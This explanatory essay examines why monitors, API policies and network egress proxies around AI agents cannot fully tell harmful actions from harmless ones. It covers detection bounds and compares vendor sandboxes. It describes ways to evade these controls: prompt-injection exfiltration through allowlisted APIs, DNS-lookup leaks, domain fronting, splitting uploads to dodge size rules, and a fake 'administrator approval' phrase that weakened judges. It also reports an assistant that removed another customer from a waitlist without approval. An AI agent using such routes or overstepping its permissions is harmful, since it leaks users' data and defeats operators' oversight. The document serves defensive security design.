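# The semantic gap between infrastructure controls and harmful agent behaviour

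## Agents, their permissions and the checks placed around them

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, running commands and using online services. Its operator grants it permissions and surrounds it with controls that allow, refuse or flag what it tries to do. The semantic gap is the difference between what a control can observe and what an action means for the people it affects. A firewall can record that an agent connected to a storage provider, but not that the files the agent deleted there were somebody's only copy. The problem is milder with ordinary programs because a programmer has fixed their steps in advance, while agents are given loosely worded goals and left to choose the steps. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, lists "underspecified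 objectives" among the differences between agents and earlier language-model systems.

### From an instruction to a packet

Suppose a developer tells an agent to "free some space in the staging environment", a copy of a service where a company tests changes before customers get them. The instruction leaves out much of what the developer has in mind. The agent can delete old logs but not a colleague's test database, and it should stay well away from anything customers depend on.

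The sentence reaches the model through the harness, the software that turns the model's output into tool calls and returns the results. The model calls a tool to list the storage volumes, then produces a plan to delete the largest one, on the grounds that it has no server attached and so nobody is using it. The plan is still in plain English, so a colleague could read it and object. But it leaves out the limits the developer didn't state, and it relies on a guess that the volume is unused, when the list shows only that no server is attached.

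Next the model emits a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and its arguments. Here the tool is a shell, and the argument is a command that runs the storage provider's program with the word "delete" and the volume's identifier. The harness passes this command to the shell without the conversation or the model's reasoning, and the operating system starts the program with a few words of input. The identifier is a string of letters and digits that may not show whether the volume belongs to staging or to the live service.

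The running program makes system calls, requests to the core of the operating system to open a file, read it or connect to another machine. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposal for an operating system built around agents, describes these calls as "neutral in isolation". A backup and a theft, for example, use the same ones. The calls also accumulate quickly. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent download and build a C project whose documentation led it to a planted instruction. Their tracing tool recorded 521 events during the episode and merged them into 37.

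The program now composes an HTTP request, the kind of message that web services exchange. It contains a method (DELETE), an address with the volume's identifier in it, and an access token, a string of characters that shows the provider which account the request comes from. The request doesn't include the task, and nothing in it shows that an agent chose the action unless the company issued the agent its own token. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes this problem on the company's own servers, which could not tell a request from Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, from one sent by any other program.

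Finally, the program encrypts the request and sends it. A device on the network between the company and the provider can still read the hostname and measure the amount and timing of traffic, but it can't read the encrypted method or identifier. A request to list the volumes and a request to delete one go to the same host, so they look much alike to the device.

### Where the three controls sit

A model-based action monitor is an AI model that reads the agent's proposed or completed actions and judges whether they are acceptable. It sits near the top of this path, in the harness or beside it, and receives the tool call, often with some of the conversation. If it checks actions before they run, it can stop a command before the shell executes any of it.

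API-level policy applies at the service that receives the request, or at a gateway in front of it. An API is the set of operations that a service offers to other programs. The service decrypts the request and can check the caller's identity, the operation, the resource and the arguments against its rules. The decision depends largely on the access token. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describes a capability, an unforgeable ticket that a system accepts as "incontestable proof" of the holder's right to use a particular object. An access token does a similar job, but a single token often covers everything an account may do, so if the account may delete volumes, the provider will carry out a request to delete one.

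Network policy sits between these two and sets which connections an agent may open. Operators commonly run an agent's commands in a sandbox, a confined environment enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine. Traffic can leave the sandbox only through an egress proxy, which refuses connections to any destination not on an allowlist. Anthropic states in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that the built-in proxy decides by hostname and does not decrypt traffic by default. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, likewise states that the proxy for its agent sandboxes restricts domains but not the content of traffic.

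Claude Code also shows that these layers can cover one agent unevenly. Permission rules, and in one mode a classifier, check the text of a command before it runs. The operating system then confines the running process in a sandbox, even if the command does more than its name suggests. But the sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tool for fetching web pages follows the permission rules but not the sandbox's domain list, so it may still be able to reach a host that the proxy blocks for shell commands.

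The component that should prevent this is called a reference monitor. It permits or refuses each request according to a policy. The idea goes back to work on US Air Force computers in the early 1970s, which set three requirements: nobody can tamper with the monitor, every request passes through it (now called complete mediation), and it is small enough to analyse and test completely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and two security groups, applies the idea to agents. It draws an action boundary around the model, consisting of every interface through which the agent can read or change anything outside. The paper allows the monitor to consist of several enforcement points, such as proxies and tool gateways, provided that together they cover every security-relevant action.

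Complete mediation is a demanding standard, but it guarantees only that every access is checked. A proxy that inspects every connection but checks only the hostname will allow a deletion request if it allows a listing request to the same host.

### The semantic gap

The term "semantic gap" comes from research on virtual machines, which are software imitations of a computer. In 2001 computer scientists proposed moving whole operating systems into virtual machines so that logging and intrusion detection could run underneath, where an intruder who had taken over the operating system could not switch them off. At that level, however, a service can read only disk blocks, memory and network packets, not files or users. To detect changes to a system file, it first has to work out from the disk layout which blocks make up that file. The semantic gap is this difference between the data a service can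 read and the information it needs. As a partial remedy, the researchers suggested that a service could rebuild the missing information by parsing file-system formats and network protocols, which many operating systems share. They thought this might become impossible if the intruder modified the operating system itself.

For agents, the upper side of the gap is someone's purpose, which has no standard machine-readable form. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues used the term "semantic gap" for the distance between an agent's high-level intent and its low-level actions, and criticised existing tools for covering only one side or the other. Logs inside the application record the model's reasoning but lose track of it once a shell command starts another program. Tools that record system calls cover every process but not the reasons behind it, so they can't distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis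 script from a compromised agent writing a malicious one. *AgentSight* joins the two records and uses a second model to interpret the result. That model flagged the planted instruction in the C project. This single staged attack shows that the two records can be matched, but it is weak evidence of how often the second model judges correctly.

Later papers moved the emphasis from monitoring to enforcement. According to *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), Kubernetes, the standard system for running containers across many machines, runs agents well but falls short in what it can reason about and guarantee. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) lists questions that conventional interfaces do not address, including which objective is authoritative and who may request, approve or revoke an action.

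*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the form of the semantic gap that matters most for controls, in which people state a policy at one level of abstraction and the system has to enforce it at another. In the staging example, the policy is "delete only what nobody needs", but the nearest rule the provider can enforce is "this account may delete volumes". Ordinary software eases the problem with layers, each making the decisions it has the information for. An operating system can restrict which files a browser may write, and the browser controls which cookies go to which site. An agent, the paper argues, turns a high-level prompt into low-level tool calls with no such layers in between. The developer of a phone app can write its permissions ahead of time, but nobody can do this for an agent, because its tasks come out of a conversation and change as the work goes on.

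An agent's command passes through a shell, an operating system and a network like any other command, so the claim about missing layers goes too far if taken literally. The agent lacks a layer in the browser's position, with its own concepts for the task at hand. A company can sometimes build one. If it keeps staging in a separate account and gives the agent a token for that account alone, the provider can enforce "staging only". It is much harder to see which layer could enforce "what nobody needs", since the answer may be something only a colleague knows.

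This is also why intent is too narrow a test of harm. An agent that deletes the wrong volume by mistake has no harmful intent, and its actions match its plan, but the deletion still harms the people who needed the data.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic groups the risks of its agents by source: a user who misuses the agent, through malice or carelessness; a model that takes a harmful action nobody asked for; and an outside attacker. Any of these could cause the deletion in the staging example. The developer might have named the wrong volume, or the model might have misjudged which one was idle. An attacker might also have used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads, such as a log file, so that the agent follows them.

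The user's part is easy to overlook because the request can sound reasonable. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an imagined update agent with broad write access to company machines. An insider asks it to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. It does both because its permissions allow both. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report of a real case in which the model itself misbehaved. An AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it.

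The deletion request that reaches the storage provider can be byte-for-byte identical whichever of the three was behind it, and a control has to treat identical inputs alike. Logs have the same limitation. Anthropic's engineers write that once a poisoned document has steered an agent into leaking data, the log shows only "a successful, authorized API call". The Australian guidance likewise says that when someone with fewer rights manipulates a trusted program into acting for them, known as the confused deputy problem, the audit log carries the trusted program's name and looks legitimate.

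A monitor receives the same tool call and may also have access to the conversation. The conversation helps less when it doesn't show who wrote each part. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee by email to paste a malicious prompt into Claude Code. Because the employee pasted it, the prompt looked like the user's own request, and a classifier that judges actions against the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect.

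*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component and therefore aims to block prohibited actions "regardless of their cause". The cause still matters for preventing the next incident, because training the model better does nothing about a malicious employee.

### Semantic gaps and enforcement bugs

Some harmful actions get past a control because the control is broken, not because of a semantic gap. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, concerns the open-source package on which Claude Code's sandbox is built. An operator's policy that listed no allowed domains should have blocked all outside requests, but versions before 0.0.16 did not properly enforce the restriction, and code inside the sandbox could still make them. The rule itself was clear, and a patch fixed the enforcement bug.

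Claude Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to function. An outside researcher showed that a file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, and that the agent would then upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist, so the data was exfiltrated even though, as Anthropic's engineers wrote, the sandbox "worked perfectly".

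Elsewhere in the same article they call the proxy "the piece that failed". The two statements are compatible because the proxy followed its rule, but the rule checked destinations and the harm depended on whose account the files went to. There was no faulty code to correct, so Anthropic had to write a different rule that allows only requests with the virtual machine's own session token, and put the check at a point where the token is readable.

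A workable test is whether a flawless implementation of the written rule would have stopped the harm. It would have in the case of the empty allowlist, but not in the case of Cowork. Some cases like Cowork's are still easy to fix by removing a permission. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an attack in which Claude Code leaked secrets through a network diagnostic command that its rules let it run without asking the user. Few people would miss that permission. But Cowork needs its connection to Anthropic, and an agent meant to tidy up storage needs permission to delete.

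## What a control cannot tell apart

When an agent needs a permission to do its job, a control has to separate harmful uses of that permission from harmless ones using only what it observes. For an action a, let f(a) denote what the control observes. If the control is a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic, f(a) includes the hostname but not the operation. The control's rule bases its decision on f(a), so if a harmful action a and a harmless action b produce the same observation, f(a) = f(b), the rule blocks both or allows both. Randomizing the rule doesn't help, because it then blocks both with the same probability.

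Exact ties are the extreme case. More often an observation accompanies both kinds of action, but one kind more than the other. Two numbers then describe how well a rule does: its miss rate, the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it flags. Both depend on how much the two sets of observations overlap, which statisticians measure with the total variation distance. *Lecture Notes 27*, from a statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University, defines this as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here one distribution describes the observations that harmful actions produce, the other describes those from harmless actions, and an event is any set of observations, such as "the upload is large". At a distance of 0 the two kinds of action look the same on average, and at 1 they never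 share an observation. For any rule,

miss rate + false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance.

Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves a lower bound on the sum of a rule's miss rate and false-alarm rate. Suppose a rule blocks a set of observations that includes a share H of harmful actions and a share G of harmless ones. The miss rate is 1 − H and the false-alarm rate is G, so they add up to 1 − (H − G). The total variation distance is the largest value of H − G over all possible sets, so the sum is at least 1 minus that distance. The rule that reaches this minimum blocks exactly the observations that harmful actions are more likely to produce than harmless ones.

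### A proxy that sees only size

Suppose a hypothetical proxy can observe only whether an upload is large or small, and 60% of harmful uploads are large, compared with 10% of harmless ones. The distance is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the rates of misses and false alarms must add up to at least 50%. Blocking only large uploads achieves this minimum, with 40% misses and 10% false alarms. The operator can reduce either rate further, but the total will rise. For example, blocking every upload eliminates misses but raises false alarms to 100%, which might still be the right choice for a hospital's patient records.

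Suppose the proxy also sees whose account receives the file. Suppose too that 90% of harmful uploads go to an account outside the company, compared with 5% of harmless ones, such as a report for an outside auditor, and that whether the account is outside the company is independent of file size within each group.

| What the proxy observes | Share of harmful uploads | Share of harmless uploads |
|---|---|---|
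| Large, outside account | 54% | 0.5% |
| Small, outside account | 36% | 4.5% |
| Large, company account | 6% | 9.5% |
| Small, company account | 4% | 85.5% |

Harmful uploads are the more likely source only in the first two rows, by 53.5 and 31.5 points, which add up to a distance of 0.85. The best rule blocks every upload to an outside account. It misses 10% of harmful uploads and blocks 5% of harmless ones. The rule no longer uses size, because a large upload to the company's own account is now more typical of harmless work.

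These rates describe a single decision about a known mix of uploads. An agent may try again after a refusal. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n harmful attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − miss rate)ⁿ (Ray, 2026, *What Can Be Enforced?*). At a 10% miss rate, at least one of seven attempts is slightly more likely than not to get through. An attacker who learns that the first proxy looks only at size can also change the mix by splitting every file into small pieces, so that the rule against large uploads misses everything. More generally, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) argues that a low average error puts no limit on the loss when an adversary picks the cases. And where harm is rare, even 5% of the harmless uploads can outnumber all the harmful ones.

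### Missing information and poor judgement

Ray proves that no rule or combination of rules can beat the best trade-off between misses and false alarms that the available information allows. Combining three models that read the same text therefore cannot beat the limit set by that text. Finer information never makes the best trade-off worse, but it may not improve it, as with size in the table.

A control can also fail to make full use of the information it has. *The Oversight Gap* (2026), a study of leaks between customers who share one service, separates this failure from the limits of what a control can observe. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful cases a monitor catches and the share of harmless cases it clears. The best possible value is ½ + ½ × the distance, or 75% for the proxy that observes only size. If a monitor with the same information scored 65%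 on the same uploads, it would lose 25 points because it observes only size and another 10 because it uses that information poorly. Better training could recover only those 10 points.

Ray's experiment shows that a control can fail because it lacks the source of an instruction or because it can't use that information. The experiment used two versions of each of 123 tool calls from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents. The text of both versions was identical, but in one the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from the output of a tool, where an attacker might have planted it. A judge that reads only the action must score 0.5 at picking out the unauthorised version, the same as guessing. When the source of the instruction was included, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.967, one with 3 billion scored 0.561, and one with half a billion still scored 0.5.

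Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help a control tell apart cases that look identical in those records. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proves that an agent facing two situations that look alike gains nothing from repeating the lookups it already has, and needs a new one. According to *The Agent Knew* (2026), this holds even for a monitor that reads the model's internal activations, because these depend only on the model and the text it has processed so far. In the staging example, if nothing in that text shows that a colleague still needs the volume, the activations can't show it either. Someone has to find this out before the deletion, for instance by asking the colleague.

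### What a monitor can enforce by watching

The rules so far each apply to a single action. A monitor can also keep a record of earlier actions, but even with a complete record and no errors, there are policies it could not enforce. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, identified this limit for mechanisms that monitor a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule, a class that includes firewalls and reference monitors. Such a mechanism observes one execution, without access to the program's future or to what the program would have done with other inputs, and it must reject a bad execution after a finite number of steps. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are policies requiring that some specified bad thing never happens.

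One example in the paper is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks every send in the second state.

The absence of information leakage is not a safety property, so a monitor that watches one execution can't enforce it exactly. Whether a message leaks information depends on what the agent would have written in other executions that never took place. Suppose an agent reads a company's confidential price limit and then writes to a supplier, "We will reply on Friday." If the agent would have written this whatever the limit was, the message reveals nothing about it. But if the agent would have written "Monday" for a low limit, the supplier can learn something from "Friday". The execution is the same in both cases, so the monitor can't tell them apart.

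The monitor can instead enforce the stricter ban on sending after reading. Every message then leaves before the agent has seen the price limit, so its content can't depend on the limit. But the monitor also stops the harmless message about Friday. Information-flow systems, which label data and restrict where it may go, rely on stricter approximations of this kind. Even the strict rule works only if its definition of "send" is complete, and Schneider warns that some ways of sending may lie "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The network diagnostic command that leaked secrets from Claude Code was one of these.

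Stopping a program also requires control over the step in question. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refined the theory by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor that reads an agent's log after the fact can only observe the agent's actions.

Ray extends Schneider's result to agents whose tool calls can't be undone. A gate in front of the calls can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access. It can't enforce "a confirmation eventually follows every payment", because it can't recall a payment once it has gone out, and refusing the payment would block runs in which the confirmation would have followed. A gate can enforce a rule of the form "never email personal data to an unapproved recipient", but something has to decide what counts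 as personal data. If a model does this, the control is again subject to the model's misses and false alarms.

### Judging code before it runs

The first argument seems not to apply to a control that reads a program's full text, because the control observes a different text for each program. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, still limits such a control. It states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Amer and colleagues restate the theorem for actions, saying that no procedure can always determine from a program's text whether it will perform a harmful one.

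The proof uses a program that runs a computation and deletes a database only if that computation finishes. The program is therefore harmful exactly when the computation finishes. A procedure that could always tell whether such a program is harmful could also tell whether any computation finishes, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, calls the obstacle "computational, not informational". The program's text fully determines its behaviour, but no method can work out from the text in every case whether the program is harmful. Running the program proves that it is harmful if it deletes the database, but however long it runs without doing so, it may still delete the database later.

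The theorem in its pure form doesn't apply to real computers, because they have finite memory and operators can set time limits. Pérez-Acle shows that a time limit makes a perfect check possible, but that for some programs any such check must take about as long as running them to the limit. Most programs are easier to check. In a simulation of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. Among unsafe programs of 24 instructions, a test that ran each one for eight steps missed 30.2%, and a test of 128 steps missed none. However, results from random programs are weak evidence about code written to pass inspection, and for every faster check in the study, Pérez-Acle could generate a program that defeated it.

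One way around the theorem is to accept only programs that a checker can prove safe. The verifier for small programs that extend the Linux kernel does this, so it rejects some safe programs. Another way is to check each action when the program attempts it. Amer and colleagues show that if a monitor sees every action and can stop any of them, it enforces a ban on a named set of actions without error, even though nobody could have predicted those actions from the code. Such a monitor fails when the harm lies in the content of an ordinary action. Saving a file is harmless in itself, but the file may contain harmful code that a colleague will run next week.

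### Authority used for someone else's purpose

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an access control that correctly identified the program and the file it requested, but allowed a write it should have blocked. At Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, the compiler kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the operators gave it the right to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had the right to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

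Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler couldn't refuse all files in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. Refusing the billing file by name would have led to a growing list of other sensitive files to refuse. The problem arose because the compiler acted with two authorities, its own for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, and couldn't specify which one it was using for a particular request.

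His remedy was the capability, the unforgeable ticket that Saltzer and Schroeder had described. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it. The remedy adds the authority behind each request to f(a).

An agent that reads a stranger's web page while holding its user's access token is in the same position as the compiler. But the compiler's programmers could write separate code for each of the two files, with each piece using its own capability. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a language model receives trusted and untrusted text as a single stream. Separate tokens for separate tasks still help, provided that software outside the model chooses which token a request carries. They don't help when an agent mistakenly deletes something its user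 has the right to delete.

### The price of seeing more

The second upload rule was much better than the first because it observed more, but observing more also exposes sensitive data. The proxy has to decrypt the connection to learn which account receives a file. It then handles passwords, access tokens and private messages in readable form, and an intruder who takes over the proxy can read them too. Similarly, a monitor that checks the conversation to find out who asked for an action also reads whatever else the user wrote there. If the operator keeps the monitor's records, they become another store of sensitive data to protect.

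Observation also takes time. Schneider notes that a policy on a program's complete state could require a check at every machine instruction, whereas checks on file access add little overhead because the operating system already handles each request. If each of an agent's tool calls must wait for a second model, that model's reading time delays every call.

The trusted component also grows. When a policy relies on labels attached to data, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the labels and the software that updates them as part of the trusted component. A proxy that identifies accounts has to parse each provider's request format, and a mistake in the parsing code can undo the protection.

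Extra text can even make a judge worse if an attacker wrote some of it. Ray took descriptions of harmful goals and appended a fixed phrase of 16 tokens (words or parts of words) that claimed prior approval from an administrator. Miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models tested. Ray tested written instructions rather than live tool calls, so the size of the effect may differ for working agents.

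### Limiting damage without telling actions apart

The bound applies only to rules that try to separate harmful actions from harmless ones. It doesn't limit how much a control can reduce harm by making every action less dangerous. A stolen photograph and a stolen customer database each count as one miss in a miss rate, even though the losses to the company are very different.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a gate where the model may only propose actions from a fixed list, and an ordinary program checks each proposal against the policy. If the program is correct and nothing bypasses it, no text the model produces can cause an action the policy forbids. This guarantee covers only authorisation, so the model may still choose a permitted action that the user didn't want.

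Operators can then reduce the blast radius, which is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. A storage provider that keeps deleted volumes for thirty days protects the colleague in the staging example, even if it has no information about that colleague. Similarly, a cap of €500 a day on transfers to each recipient limits the loss from fraudulent payments, even though the gate can't distinguish them from genuine ones. An attacker with twenty accounts could still collect €10,000 in a day, so the operator also needs a cap on the daily total. Someone will also have to approve genuine payments above the recipient cap, such as a €600 invoice.

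## What network policy observes

Network rules can distinguish actions only by what a firewall or proxy can read at each stage of a request, such as the staging agent's request to delete a storage volume.

### The traces of one request

The agent's program queries a name server for the numerical address that matches the storage provider's hostname, using the Domain Name System (DNS). These lookups are traditionally unencrypted, so anyone on the network path can read the hostname. Newer programs can encrypt them, which leaves an observer with little more than the name server's address.

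A DNS lookup can also carry data out, because the query may be forwarded to a server that the domain's owner controls. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a network diagnostic command that leaked secrets from Claude Code this way, by looking up a name that contained them. A firewall that checked only connections would have acted too late, because the lookup happens before any connection is made.

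Next the program opens a connection to the address on a numbered port that indicates the type of service, normally 443 for encrypted web traffic. The address often doesn't identify the site, because hosting companies and content delivery networks place many customers' sites behind the same addresses.

TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, begins with a handshake. The program's first message in the handshake gives the hostname in plain text, in the Server Name Indication field, because a server that hosts many sites needs the hostname before it can prove its identity and start encrypting. After the handshake, the rest of the request is encrypted.

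Only the size and timing of traffic remain visible. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026), a study of attackers who store encrypted traffic hoping to read it later, describes classifiers that guess the destination from these measurements as likely to be noisy and expensive to run. Size reveals a sudden upload of several gigabytes, but it barely distinguishes the staging agent's request to delete a volume from its request to list volumes.

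### Encrypted server names

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) also hides the server name. Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026) define it in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, which became a proposed internet standard in March 2026. The program fetches a public key through DNS, encrypts its real first message with that key and wraps the result in an outer message with a generic hostname. An observer can read only the outer name, but can still identify the site if the program looks it up without encryption or if the site has an address to itself.

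In *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues scanned 13.4 million domains and found ECH active on 8.2% of them in February 2025. Cloudflare, a content delivery network that had switched ECH on by default for free customers, accounted for 99.99% of those domains. In Firefox data from April to September 2025, about one in five users made at least one ECH connection a day.

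Most connections still exposed the name. Firefox made roughly 180 million real ECH handshakes a day, compared with more than 60 billion that carried a random dummy value in the ECH field. Browsers send dummy values so that network equipment can't block ECH without also blocking ordinary traffic. All these figures predate the final standard, so use has probably grown. The command-line tools that agents run may lag behind browsers, because many of these tools use the OpenSSL encryption library, which did not yet support ECH in early 2026.

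Where Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) is in use, a firewall that inspects passing traffic can read only the outer server name. Cloudflare's outer name can cover more than a million sites, so the firewall has to allow them all or refuse them all. Russia refuses them all. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026) discusses what this means for threat detection and content filtering in schools and companies.

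The egress proxies around coding agents are less affected, because programs must request connections by hostname. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's proxy looks up a hostname only after checking that the allowlist permits it. This should also stop commands from sending data to unlisted domains through DNS lookups.

The proxy relies on the name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns of domain fronting, in which a program asks for an allowed host and then, inside the encrypted connection, requests a different site on the same shared infrastructure. A proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic can't compare the two names.

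### What decryption adds

To read an encrypted request, a proxy has to stand in for the destination. It presents its own certificate to the program, decrypts the request, checks it and sends it on over a second encrypted connection. The program normally accepts that certificate only if the operator has installed the proxy's certificate authority inside the sandbox.

The staging agent's two requests now look different because one uses GET and the other uses DELETE. The proxy can also read the body and the headers, including the access token. But it still cannot determine whether a colleague needs the volume.

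A proxy may decrypt a request and check only part of it. Claude Code has an experimental decryption setting that lets the proxy replace a placeholder with a real password or token on the way out, so that the agent's commands never contain the secret, but the setting adds no content filtering. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software for agents, does filter requests. According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, its rules for ordinary web requests match the method, path and query parameters (the named values at the end of a web address), but not the body. A rule that lets an agent upload test data to an address therefore also lets it upload customer records there.

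### Current designs and their defaults

The designs in the table differ in what a rule can match and in what an agent can reach when no rules exist.

| Design | Default | What a rule can match |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's machine | Sandbox off; once on, the allowlist starts empty and the user gets a prompt for each new host | Host and port |
| OpenAI Codex in the cloud | No internet access while the agent works | Domain; optionally, read-only methods |
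| OpenAI Codex on the user's machine | No network access for commands | Host |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Only destinations in the policy; the supplied policy suits Claude Code | Host, port, program, method, path and query parameters |
| NVIDIA NemoClaw | A short baseline list plus package registries and Hugging Face; the operator gets a prompt for anything else | As for OpenShell |

Claude Code's default has exceptions that the table leaves out. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands outside the sandbox unless the user has set it to exit instead. Access to unlisted hosts also depends on the permission mode. In the ordinary interactive mode the user decides, while in auto mode a classifier reviews the hosts each command requests. The mode that skips permission prompts allows the connection. A strict setting blocks unlisted hosts in every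 mode.

In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, setup scripts have full internet access to install software, but the agent then starts without any. An operator who turns access on can begin with an empty allowlist, allow everything, or use a preset for common software dependencies. The preset in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* has about 70 domains, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. The operator can also limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which by convention only read data.

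On a user's own machine, Codex runs commands without network access by default. If the user turns access on, it is unrestricted. Domain rules take effect only if the user also turns on a separate proxy feature, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The proxy then blocks every external destination until the user adds allowed ones. GitHub limits its Copilot coding agent's internet access with a firewall by default.

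OpenShell's proxy allows a connection only when the destination and the program making the request both match the same block of the policy, according to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*. In NemoClaw, which packages agents such as OpenClaw to run inside OpenShell, the check covers the program's location and a cryptographic fingerprint of its file, according to NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound network connections?* (2026). An attacker's program therefore can't pass the check by taking an approved program's name.

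According to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*, NemoClaw's baseline allows only OpenClaw's own program to reach the npm registry, a public library of JavaScript packages, and only with GET requests. The baseline does not include GitHub. The default "balanced" tier adds presets for npm, the Python registry PyPI, the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and the installer Homebrew.

A program's identity is still weak evidence of what it is doing. Node, one of the approved programs in the baseline, runs whatever JavaScript file it receives. The fingerprint shows that Node is unmodified, but not whether the script it is running is harmful.

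### Reading with POST, sending with GET

Read-only limits assume that GET fetches data and POST sends it. Git, the standard tool for sharing code, breaks this assumption because its downloads use both methods. An early version of NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* allows Git downloads from GitHub by permitting GET on one path and POST on another. It omits the separate path that uploads use. A filter that allowed only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS would block the harmless POST that a download needs, whereas the path rule correctly separates downloads from uploads.

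NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026) recommends allowing GET requests to a necessary service while blocking POST and PUT requests that could carry data out. But a GET request can also carry data in its address. *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), by PromptArmor, a company that researches threats to language-model products, gives the example of Google Forms, which accepts form answers in the address. Blocking POST and PUT therefore closes the widest channel for stolen data, but a password or access key would still fit in the address of a GET request.

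Such limits are more useful against some kinds of damage, such as deletion. OpenShell's "read-write" preset allows POST, PUT and PATCH but not DELETE, so it would stop the staging agent's request, but it would also stop the agent from deleting volumes that nobody needs. The protection depends on the provider using DELETE for deletions, since a service can put many operations behind one address and method.

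Method and path rules also apply only where the operator has enabled inspection. If an OpenShell rule specifies no protocol, the proxy passes the encrypted stream through without reading it. NVIDIA's example for installing Python packages specifies none, so it limits connections to PyPI's hosts and two installer programs but does not limit those programs to downloading.

### Refusal whatever the intent

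A network rule does not depend on why an agent wants to connect. If a destination is not on a strict allowlist, the proxy refuses it whether the user made a mistake, the model misjudged the task or an attacker planted an instruction. After an internal phishing exercise, Anthropic argued that only limits on the environment, such as egress controls that block an upload "regardless of intent", would have stopped the attack.

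The decisions are also predictable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists three advantages of explicit policies. People can explain each decision by pointing to a rule, check the policy and its enforcement against a specification, and tighten the policy without allowing anything it previously blocked. If an operator removes google.com from an allowlist, the proxy still refuses every destination it refused before. Retraining a classifier doesn't guarantee this, because an update that catches one attack may make it miss another.

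Predictable rules are just as consistent when they block legitimate work. The default policy described in the current version of NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* covers everything Claude Code needs, but if an operator runs Codex under it, the proxy blocks Codex's calls to its own model. OpenShell logs the host, port, program and reason for each refusal, so the operator can easily find the cause and add the missing rule.

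A firm boundary can also reduce how often an agent interrupts its user. Anthropic reports that Claude Code showed 84% fewer permission prompts after it introduced the sandbox, which restricts both file and network access. Designs that ask a person about each unlisted host lose part of this benefit. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts of all kinds, and habitual approval weakens an allowlist that grows with each approval. In NemoClaw, an approved destination stays open for the rest of the session, and in Claude Code the user can make the approval permanent.

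### Shared domains and wildcards

Anthropic's engineers originally thought of an allowlist as a filter on destinations. After Cowork users' files leaked through Anthropic's own API, they proposed treating each entry as a "capability grant" that allows every function anyone can reach through the listed domain.

A domain like github.com has many functions. A developer allows it so that an agent can download code, but anyone with an account can also publish a repository there. PromptArmor points out that a planted instruction could make the agent upload private data to a public page on the site, or fetch further instructions that an attacker has posted. The npm registry has the same problem, because it accepts packages from anyone with a free account. Both services are on Codex's preset list for common dependencies. Leaving them off would make the agent safer but prevent it from installing much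 of the software it needs.

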